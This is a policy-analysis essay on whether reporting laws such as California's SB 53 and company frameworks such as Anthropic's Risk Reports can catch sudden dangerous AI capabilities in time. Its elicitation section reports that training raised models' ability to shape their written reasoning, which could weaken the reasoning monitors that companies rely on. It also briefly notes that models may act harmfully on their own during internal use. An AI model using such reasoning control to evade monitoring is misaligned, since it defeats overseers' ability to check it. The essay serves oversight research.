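# Sudden dangerous AI capabilities and the timing of disclosure, incident reporting and safeguards

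## The stages of developing a model and the rules attached to each

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some frontier models have dangerous capabilities, meaning they could contribute to large-scale harm, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software or helping someone make a biological weapon. US states have so far dealt with such capabilities mainly by making companies report on them. But reports take time to write, send and read, and a model can gain a capability during training or between tests. Whether a report can still be useful therefore depends a good deal on how far the model has moved from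 training towards release.

### From training to release

A model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it.

In initial training, or pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Only the company's own staff can use the model at this point. A firm that rents out the chips presumably knows that a large run is under way, but not what the model can do. California's SB 53 already applies to a company that has started to train a frontier model, but does not require it to announce the run (*California SB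 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

Further training, called post-training, prepares this base model for use. Developers train it on narrower material, reward good outputs, and alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from this stage and from using more computing power when the model runs. A model can therefore acquire a dangerous capability long after the most expensive part of its training has ended.

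Capability evaluations measure whether a model can do a given dangerous thing. Their results depend on elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Suppose a model finds 3 of 20 planted software flaws when a tester simply asks, and 12 when the tester adds debugging tools and allows repeated attempts, with no change to the model's weights. If the company had set 10 flaws in advance as its threshold, the level of capability at which it must have stronger safeguards, only the more thorough test would have shown that the model was past it. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as protecting the weights against theft, filtering dangerous requests or monitoring what users do.

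Besides staff, a few outside evaluators may see the model during testing. SB 53 does not count this as deployment. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

The next stage is internal use, in which the company uses the model for its own work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a period of weeks or months before a possible release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. Some models may never be released outside the company.

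Employees often use models with fewer restrictions than customers will later have. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and to internal systems that can read private code or launch new training runs. They explain that outsiders know little about this stage because internal use produces none of the user complaints, research papers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors that follow a release, and a regulator cannot independently find out which models exist. State laws require large developers to send the authorities periodic summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that there is no standard procedure for reporting on models used internally. California's law also requires companies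 to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper observe that the law does not define "extensively".

Some companies then give limited access to partners. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly but released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. On a plain reading of SB 53, a partner that uses a model to secure its own software is a third party with access "for use", so this step would already count as deployment, unlike lending the model to an evaluator. Deployment obliges a company to publish a transparency report, which for large developers includes a summary of the model's catastrophic risks and the results of its tests.

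A company can release a model to the public in two ways. It can offer a hosted service, where users send requests to the company's computers and the company keeps the weights, so it can add filters or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download and copy. Bengio and colleagues warn that models released this way cannot be recalled and that their safeguards are easier to remove. Both kinds of release make the model's existence public, but not necessarily everything it can do.

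The last stage is modification after release, which has no fixed end. Developers retrain models, connect them to databases and add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and use tools. If the weights are downloadable, outsiders can make these changes too. SB 53 requires a company that deploys a "substantially modified" version to publish a new transparency report, but the company sets out in its own framework how it decides which changes qualify. A change the company considers minor can therefore add a capability without leading to a new report.

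The stages are less distinct in practice because developers go back and forth between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that AI agents, which plan and act on their own over many steps, blur the boundaries further because tests before deployment predict their behaviour poorly. It still uses the usual stages because existing laws and standards do.

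### Five kinds of rule

Periodic disclosures, such as the regular summaries on internal use, are reports due at fixed intervals regardless of what has happened. An incident report is a notice that a company must send to an authority within a set time after discovering a harmful or alarming event. How many events the rule covers depends on exactly how it defines such an event.

In review after release, people outside the company examine the model. They may be researchers, customers or government testers, and they usually start from what the company has published. Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an independent firm, but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law rather than testing what a new model can do.

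A release gate is a test or approval that a model must pass before release. None of the three state laws assigns an official to approve models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the review is voluntary.

An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and work is delayed until they are". Companies first made these commitments voluntarily, in documents called frontier safety frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. SB 53 made part of this practice mandatory by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, and to comply with it. The law does not specify what the thresholds should be or require work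 to stop when a model reaches one. Delaney and colleagues write that there is no minimum standard for the plan. Under this law, a company can therefore bind itself to either a strict if-then commitment or a vague one.

| Rule | What triggers it | When its clock starts | Who receives the information | Does anyone gain the power to stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic disclosure | The calendar | At the previous report, or on a date in an agreed schedule | A state office, in confidence | No |
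| Incident report | An event that fits the legal definition | When the company discovers the event or has good reason to believe it happened | A state office; the police or another safety agency if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Review after release | Release of a new or substantially modified model | On release | The public, including outside researchers; government testers where they take part | Not under the state laws; a company can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall downloaded weights |
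| Release gate | A company's plan to release a model | Before release, when the company submits the model | Whoever must approve the release | Yes, by withholding approval |
| If-then commitment | A test result at or above a threshold | When the result comes in | Decision-makers in the company; outsiders only if the commitment provides for it | Yes, but usually only the company itself |

The last column shows how reporting differs from the rules that apply earlier. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and it or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Attorney General can also sue a large developer for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report or breaks its own framework. SB 53 gives neither office authority to halt training, internal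 use or release.

### Why US states chose reporting

California first considered a stricter approach. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before they began training a model, and to submit to yearly independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It would also have barred the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it under pressure from industry lobbyists and national Democratic leaders, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, and convened a group of experts. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which SB 53 put into law in September. The analysis in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the result "very light-touch" and says that, to satisfy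 opponents, legislators dropped independent audits, narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and took risk assessments for internal models out of public view. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason of principle for the lighter approach, presenting the law as a way to gather evidence about a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

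New York had a similar experience with its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have worked as a release gate. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the March 2026 amendments as aligning the act with California's law. Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026 and added its audit requirement. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national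 standard. However, only California's law was in force during 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law takes effect in stages up to 2028.

### When a rule is fast enough

The legislatures chose incident reporting with new capabilities in mind. The opening findings of SB 53 state that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The New York State Senate (2026) reused this sentence in its bill to amend the RAISE Act, but shortened the quoted phrase to "monitor effectively". New York's version is easier to defend, because a report can inform officials without giving them any means to act.

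The question for each rule is therefore whether the information arrives, and whether someone can act on it, before the capability can do harm. Let *A* be the day the capability appears, *L* the number of days until someone with the power to act learns of it, *R* the number of days that person then needs to restrain the model, and *H* the first day on which the capability can do harm. The rule is fast enough if

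*A* + *L* + *R* ≤ *H*.

If the person is an official, *L* is at least as long as the reporting lag, which is the time between a capability appearing and someone outside the company learning of it. *L* can be shorter for an if-then commitment that a company applies to itself, because nobody outside the company has to learn of the capability first. If a law gives officials no power to stop a model, *R* depends on other laws or on whether the company is willing to act when asked.

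*H* depends on the kind of harm. A stranger who wants to misuse a model through a hosted service has to wait for its release, so the period of internal use gives everyone else a head start. For Mythos Preview, that period lasted at least six weeks before the announcement, though the head start was shorter if the capability appeared partway through. An employee can misuse a model as soon as it works, and a thief can do so as soon as the weights are worth stealing. A model can also take harmful actions on its own while it works for the company. In these cases *H* may fall on the same day as *A*, which leaves no time for any report, so only safeguards already in place can help.

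## What makes a dangerous capability sudden

A dangerous capability is sudden if it appears or is discovered faster than people following a given rule can respond. Whether it counts as sudden therefore depends on the rule. A skill that develops over four months is sudden for a yearly audit, but perhaps not for weekly tests during training.

People who warn about sudden capabilities also mean different things by "sudden". Some mean that performance jumps when developers build a larger model. Others mean that it rises steadily, but so quickly that a lot changes between two reports. A capability can also go unnoticed in an existing model until someone finds a better way to bring it out. And a model can improve sharply in one field, such as hacking, while its average scores stay on trend. These cases need different remedies. More frequent reports would help with fast, steady progress, but a company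 cannot report a capability it has not found.

### Jumps as models grow

Larger models predict text better, and developers can estimate in advance by how much. They use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows, so a company can fit the curve to small models and extend it to estimate the loss of a large one.

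Performance on particular tasks is often less regular, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) showed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, before scores rose sharply above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. OpenAI's own paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had already noted a large jump between the two biggest versions.

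Wei and colleagues also describe a test called Word in Context, on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without the architectural changes they had suggested, after training with several times more computation. So when the best current model fails a test, even its developers may not know whether the next model will fail it too.

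In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". An exact-match test, for example, gives a model no credit for a sum unless every digit is right, so the model can get better at each digit for a long time before its score moves. When the three researchers replotted results with measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

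Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. But they said this did not let them predict when the scores would rise, and that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jumps on multiple-choice tests. Later work has also found jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results for partly trained models on two exam-style benchmarks, measured by the probability each model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still finds abrupt changes inside small models when using continuous measures.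 The dispute remains open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, presents both sides.

The dispute matters less for regulation than it may seem. Suppose a harmful task has 50 steps, the model must get every step right, and its errors are independent. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^50.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Chance that 20 test attempts all fail |
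|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 93% | 2.7% | 58% |
| 96% | 13% | 6% |
| 99% | 60.5% | practically zero |

Success on each step rises by three points from row to row, while success on the whole task grows roughly fivefold each time. Schaeffer and his co-authors would be right to call the underlying progress smooth. But a weapon that is 45 steps towards completion does not yet harm anyone, so the risk to the public depends on success on the whole task, shown in the middle column. The last column shows what an evaluator would see in 20 attempts at the whole task. The evaluator would most likely record no successes when per-step success is 90%, and none again at 93%, and might reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

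A company that measures single steps can forecast better, provided it knows what the steps are, but small errors still matter. If it forecasts 97% success per step and could be off by two percentage points either way, success on the whole task could be anywhere from 8% to 60%.

Real models fit the calculation only loosely. The emphasis on long chains of steps seems right, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The assumption that errors are independent is weaker. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

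The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on whether the model's errors are independent. If they are, a success rate of 0.5% means about one success in every 200 attempts. That may be enough for someone searching for software flaws, where a failed attempt uses few resources and a computer can recognise a success. Someone growing a pathogen loses time and materials with every failure. If the model always fails at a particular task, repeating it helps neither attacker.

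### Predicting a jump before training

Researchers have become better at forecasting jumps, though their early forecasts were poor. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliably predicting task performance from scale as still a challenge. The basic difficulty is that small models score close to zero on hard tests, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving small models help. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even a weak model scores above zero. They then fit a single curve to accuracy as a function of model size and amount of help, and use it to predict how accurate a large model would be with no help.

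They tried this on a family of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Without help, the models solved almost none of a set of school mathematics problems until about 10^22 operations. When shown half of each solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7%, so progress was measurable with about a thousandth of the computing power. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, they forecast the largest model's accuracy, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points, while the standard method was off by 13. Across all the model families and the mathematics and science tests in their main comparison, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

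Van Adrichem and colleagues say that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities, but they have not yet shown this for dangerous tasks. Their largest model in that family used a thousandth of the computation at which the state laws begin to apply, and the tests consist of questions with known answers. The method needs a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints. Worked solutions exist for known software flaws but not for attacks that nobody has yet devised, and a company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention long tasks for AI agents as a possible next application.

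### Steady progress between two reports

A capability can grow along a regular curve and still surprise people who check it only occasionally. METR tracks progress using time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

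In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is 3.6 months. If the horizon doubles every *D* months and reports come every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) between reports. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model line that can handle four-hour tasks now could handle seven-hour tasks in three months and 40-hour tasks in a year. With the older estimate of seven months, it would reach only 13-hour tasks in a year. A reporting interval that was adequate when legislators chose it can therefore become too long even without a sudden jump in capabilities.

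Scores on a single test can move much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. As in the 50-step example, the scores alone are not enough to determine whether the underlying ability jumped or rose steadily. Either way, someone who read one report in March and the next in December would not have learned of the change until after it had happened.

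Progress may also have sped up in pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The trend changed in February, so outsiders learned of it about nine months late, and only because OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Other companies presumably have the same reason to keep their figures private.

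The cause of the break is uncertain. Gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch reflects that backlog and should flatten out. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, two indices of general capability show no break, and METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. For now, the loss figures are better evidence that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026 than that dangerous capabilities will arrive seven times faster.

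There is also a dispute over how far test results carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was growing. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. It also reported in its *Notes* that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular automated test.

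This is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as a schedule for replacing employees, but it is less reassuring about some kinds of misuse. Breaking into a computer system has a clear goal and quick feedback, much like the tasks models do best. A long project that involves laboratory work and other people is closer to the messy work in Naam's comparison, so progress there may be considerably slower.

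### Late discovery

Sometimes the model already had the capability and the tests missed it. For example, suppose a model gets each step of the 50-step task right 90% of the time. Without changing the model's weights, a programmer adds software that recognises a failed step and lets the model try it once more. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of failing a step falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.5% to 60%.

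Measured gains from a better setup can be large too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Letting a model write out its reasoning seems to matter even more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that without written reasoning, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answer about half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. METR has measured time horizons of many hours for models from the same year when they could use reasoning and tools. The two studies used different tasks, so the ratio of their figures isn't meaningful, but written reasoning very likely accounts for a good part of the gap.

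Further training can have a similar effect. METR researchers trained four models on small sets of examples in which the model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. On a different set of tasks, the models' average success at controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it is about three times what a test of the original models would have shown. Companies monitor written reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that can shape its reasoning at will could make that monitoring less reliable.

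Larger training efforts after pretraining produce larger gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index, and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which developers reward good outputs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies that found large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computation, because later training often brings out latent abilities. A law that identifies risky models by the amount of computation used in training will treat such models alike.

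Whether o3 learned something new or GPT-4o already had the capability depends partly on who holds the weights. Customers of a hosted service who cannot train the model get the capability only when the company adds it, but anyone with a copy of the weights can do the extra training themselves. For protecting weights, it is safer to count a capability as present once an outsider could bring it out at a plausible cost. This moves *A*, the day the capability appears, to before the day anyone observes it, and adds the same amount of time to the delay before someone with the power to act learns of it.

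Some elicitation techniques only begin to work at a certain scale, so a company can underestimate a new model's capabilities if it measures how much improved elicitation helps its older models and adds the same amount for the new one. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step did not help models trained with less than about 10^23 operations. One method of training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but improved much larger ones. Evaluators who had tried these techniques on small models would have had reason to discard them just before they became useful.

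### A surprise in one domain

General measures of progress are averages, so they can hide a sudden jump in one skill. Imagine an index of 20 skills, each of which normally improves by 2 points in three months. If one improves by 30 points, the index rises by 3.4 points rather than 2. Analysts could easily mistake the difference for noise, particularly if a few other skills improved less than usual. If the one skill is writing working attacks on common software, they could miss the most important change. The main example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to exploit software flaws exceeded the trend.

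Averages also tend to be easier to predict than their parts. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an early finding by Ganguli and colleagues that overall loss fell smoothly with scale while performance on individual tasks often changed abruptly. METR has found similar exponential trends in time horizons in different fields, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

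Reinforcement learning causes part of this unevenness because it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that requires judgment, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures accelerated around the time companies began to use reinforcement learning heavily. It found no such acceleration on an index in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and suggests that companies had not focused their training on such conditions.

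Hacking is a checkable skill, because an attack on a test system either works or fails within minutes. This makes it one of the likelier skills to improve suddenly. Biological work gives slower and less certain feedback, so a sudden gain from this kind of training may be less likely there, although models can still learn a lot of biology from text.

### What forecasting can address

Forecasting is most useful when progress is steady, because a trend gives companies and officials an approximate date by which they should be ready, though the approximation can be poor. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities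 (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too low. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A trend can still help in choosing a reporting interval or a date for the next test, but it needs a wide margin of error, which grows as models become too capable for the tests to measure well.

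Outsiders also have less information than the companies. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up AI research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If AI does speed up its own development, most of the information needed to foresee a change of pace is inside the companies.

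Jumps in capability with scale are partly predictable if evaluators choose the dangerous task in advance, split it into steps or supply hints, and test a series of smaller models. They can then anticipate a jump in the final score, although its exact timing may still surprise them. Forecasters can reduce surprises in individual domains by applying the same approach separately to hacking, biology and other dangerous fields. A forecast of general progress cannot replace this separate tracking, which will still miss any field that nobody thought to include.

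Late discovery is the hardest case, because a forecast based on past test results will miss whatever those tests missed. Pretraining loss does not solve this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's discussion, adds that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. Forecasters can allow for typical gains from elicitation, and companies can leave a safety buffer below the level they consider dangerous, but neither can know the effect of a technique nobody has invented. The remedy is to test models again whenever methods improve, including models that have already passed.

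METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that companies use forecasts to decide what to train, and avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it recommends that they test for dangerous capabilities before employees start using a model widely.

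## Periodic reports and how long they can miss a new capability

Periodic reports follow a fixed schedule, so anyone can calculate in advance how late they may be. Once a company knows what its model can do, how long the public waits to find out depends on how often the company reports and how long each report takes to write and publish.

### The reporting lag

Suppose a company reports every *T* months. Each report describes its models as they stood on one day, the coverage date, and comes out *W* months later, once staff have written and approved it. If a capability appears the day before a coverage date, outsiders learn of it after about *W* months. If it appears the day after, they wait *T* months for the next coverage date and then another *W* months for publication. For a capability that is equally likely to appear on any day, the wait for a coverage date averages half the interval.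 The reporting lag is therefore

*T*/2 + *W* on average, and *T* + *W* at worst.

The table below assumes a writing time of one month. Its last two columns show how much capability grows in the meantime if it doubles every four months, by the same factor as before, 2^(*T*/*D*). Four months is a round figure. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit for models since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days. Over a year, capability would grow 11-fold at the short end of that interval and 5-fold at the long end.

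| Reports | Average lag | Longest lag | Growth between two reports | Growth over the longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 7 months | 13 months | 8-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Every six months | 4 months | 7 months | 2.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Quarterly | 2.5 months | 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |

Growth here means growth in time horizons, which are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Still, the yearly figures are large. Someone who reads a yearly report the day before the next one comes out has 13-month-old information.

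More frequent reports shorten the lag, but with diminishing returns, because each report takes just as long to write. Monthly reports would still lag by a month and a half on average, including a full month for writing. They would also be harder to interpret. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure, a wider margin than the 1.7-fold growth expected in a quarter. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than this suggests, because many of the errors affect both models alike, but a real change in a quarterly report could easily look like noise.

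Whether the lag matters depends on how long the company uses a model internally before announcing or releasing it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a capability was there from the first day and a report takes 30 days to write, outsiders would have learned of it from a report before the announcement only if a coverage date fell in the first 12 days. The chance of that is about 13% with quarterly reports, 7% with six-monthly reports and 3% with yearly ones. If officials then needed two weeks to act, they would have been too late in every case. GPT-4 was used internally for about six months, so a quarterly report would always have arrived at least two months before the release.

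These figures are probably optimistic. They assume the company knows about a capability as soon as it appears. If its tests miss the capability for five months, the average lag grows by five months. The figures also assume capabilities appear on random days, but a company decides when to finish a model and often chooses the coverage date too. A company that regularly finishes its large models shortly after a coverage date will have lags close to the maximum, whether or not it planned this.

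### California's yearly and quarterly duties

SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, imposes one yearly duty and one roughly quarterly duty. At least once a year, a large developer must review its safety framework and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The yearly duty concerns the company's framework and requires little information about what its models can do. A company could review its framework in January, rightly find nothing to change, and finish training a model with a new dangerous capability in February. The yearly duty would not require it to publish anything about that model for another eleven months. Even then, it could publish nothing if the framework already explained how it handles such a capability. The lag under this rule could therefore be longer than the 13 months in the table.

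The quarterly duty is more useful because it covers internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer gives the office in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or require the office to approve the schedule, so a company can choose a longer interval.

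This provision requires a company to summarise the assessments it has made, but not to make one every quarter. How often it assesses its models depends on its own framework, which it must follow and which must explain how it manages risks from internal use.

A company that assesses its models and sends summaries every quarter can still be slow to report a new capability if the two schedules fit together badly. Suppose it assesses its models on the first day of January, April, July and October, and sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter. On January 2, a model acquires a dangerous capability. The assessment on April 1 finds it, but the company sent its summary the day before. The office learns of the capability on June 30, almost six months after it appeared. If the company had sent each summary a week after the assessment, the office would have known on April 8.

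Few people can read the summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply. The provision that lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of government does not mention the summaries on internal use. The office's yearly public-safety report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents. An official who reads an alarming summary may therefore know about a capability before almost anyone else outside the company, but have no power to restrain the model and no clear authority to alert someone who does.

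### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets more specific deadlines. The policy is voluntary and no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what its competitors do, but in it Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, a report's coverage date may be up to 30 days before publication.

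If Anthropic reports as slowly as the policy allows, a capability that appears just after one coverage date can stay out of the Risk Reports for about seven months. With a report every three months, the maximum is about four months. Anthropic has published at the slow end of this range, with its first report in February 2026 and its second on August 14. The second report covered its models up to July 15, so Anthropic used all 30 days allowed.

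The company explains this pace in the policy's changelog. Until 2024 it had to run comprehensive tests every three months, and it found that this pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It introduced the coverage date so that authors would no longer have to add very recent developments at short notice. These reasons are sensible, because a rushed evaluation can miss a capability entirely and delay its disclosure by at least one more reporting cycle, which is longer than the extra month a careful evaluation might take.

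To make up for the slow schedule, Anthropic also promises analyses of individual models between Risk Reports. It must publish one when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic has published such an analysis for Mythos Preview.

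For internal models, the effect of the rule depends on how quickly Anthropic determines that the risk has risen significantly. Suppose a model with a new capability enters internal use on March 1, and Anthropic makes that determination on May 10. It must publish by June 9, 100 days after staff gained access to the capability.

| Situation | Longest time until Anthropic must publish |
|---|---|
| New capability in a released model, with Risk Reports every six months | About 7 months |
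| New capability in a released model, with Risk Reports every three months | About 4 months |
| Internal model; Anthropic determines on the first day that the risk is significantly higher | 30 days |
| Internal model; Anthropic determines this after 70 days | 100 days |
| Internal model; Anthropic never determines this | No deadline while the model stays internal |

The last row follows from how the policy defines the scope of a Risk Report. Regular reports cover every released model, but they have to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has made the same determination about it. Internal models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always count. For all others, the 30 days start when the company makes that judgement, not when a test gives a worrying result. Staff may spend weeks debating in good faith what a result means, and no deadline applies while they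 do. Outsiders do not see the results, so they cannot check when the judgement should have been made.

The August report shows how hard such a judgement can be. It described "Model 2", which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) compared two of the measurements. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of the released model Mythos 5 on a general capability index, or about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone could reasonably conclude from the index that the risk had hardly changed, though the other test gives reasonable grounds to disagree.

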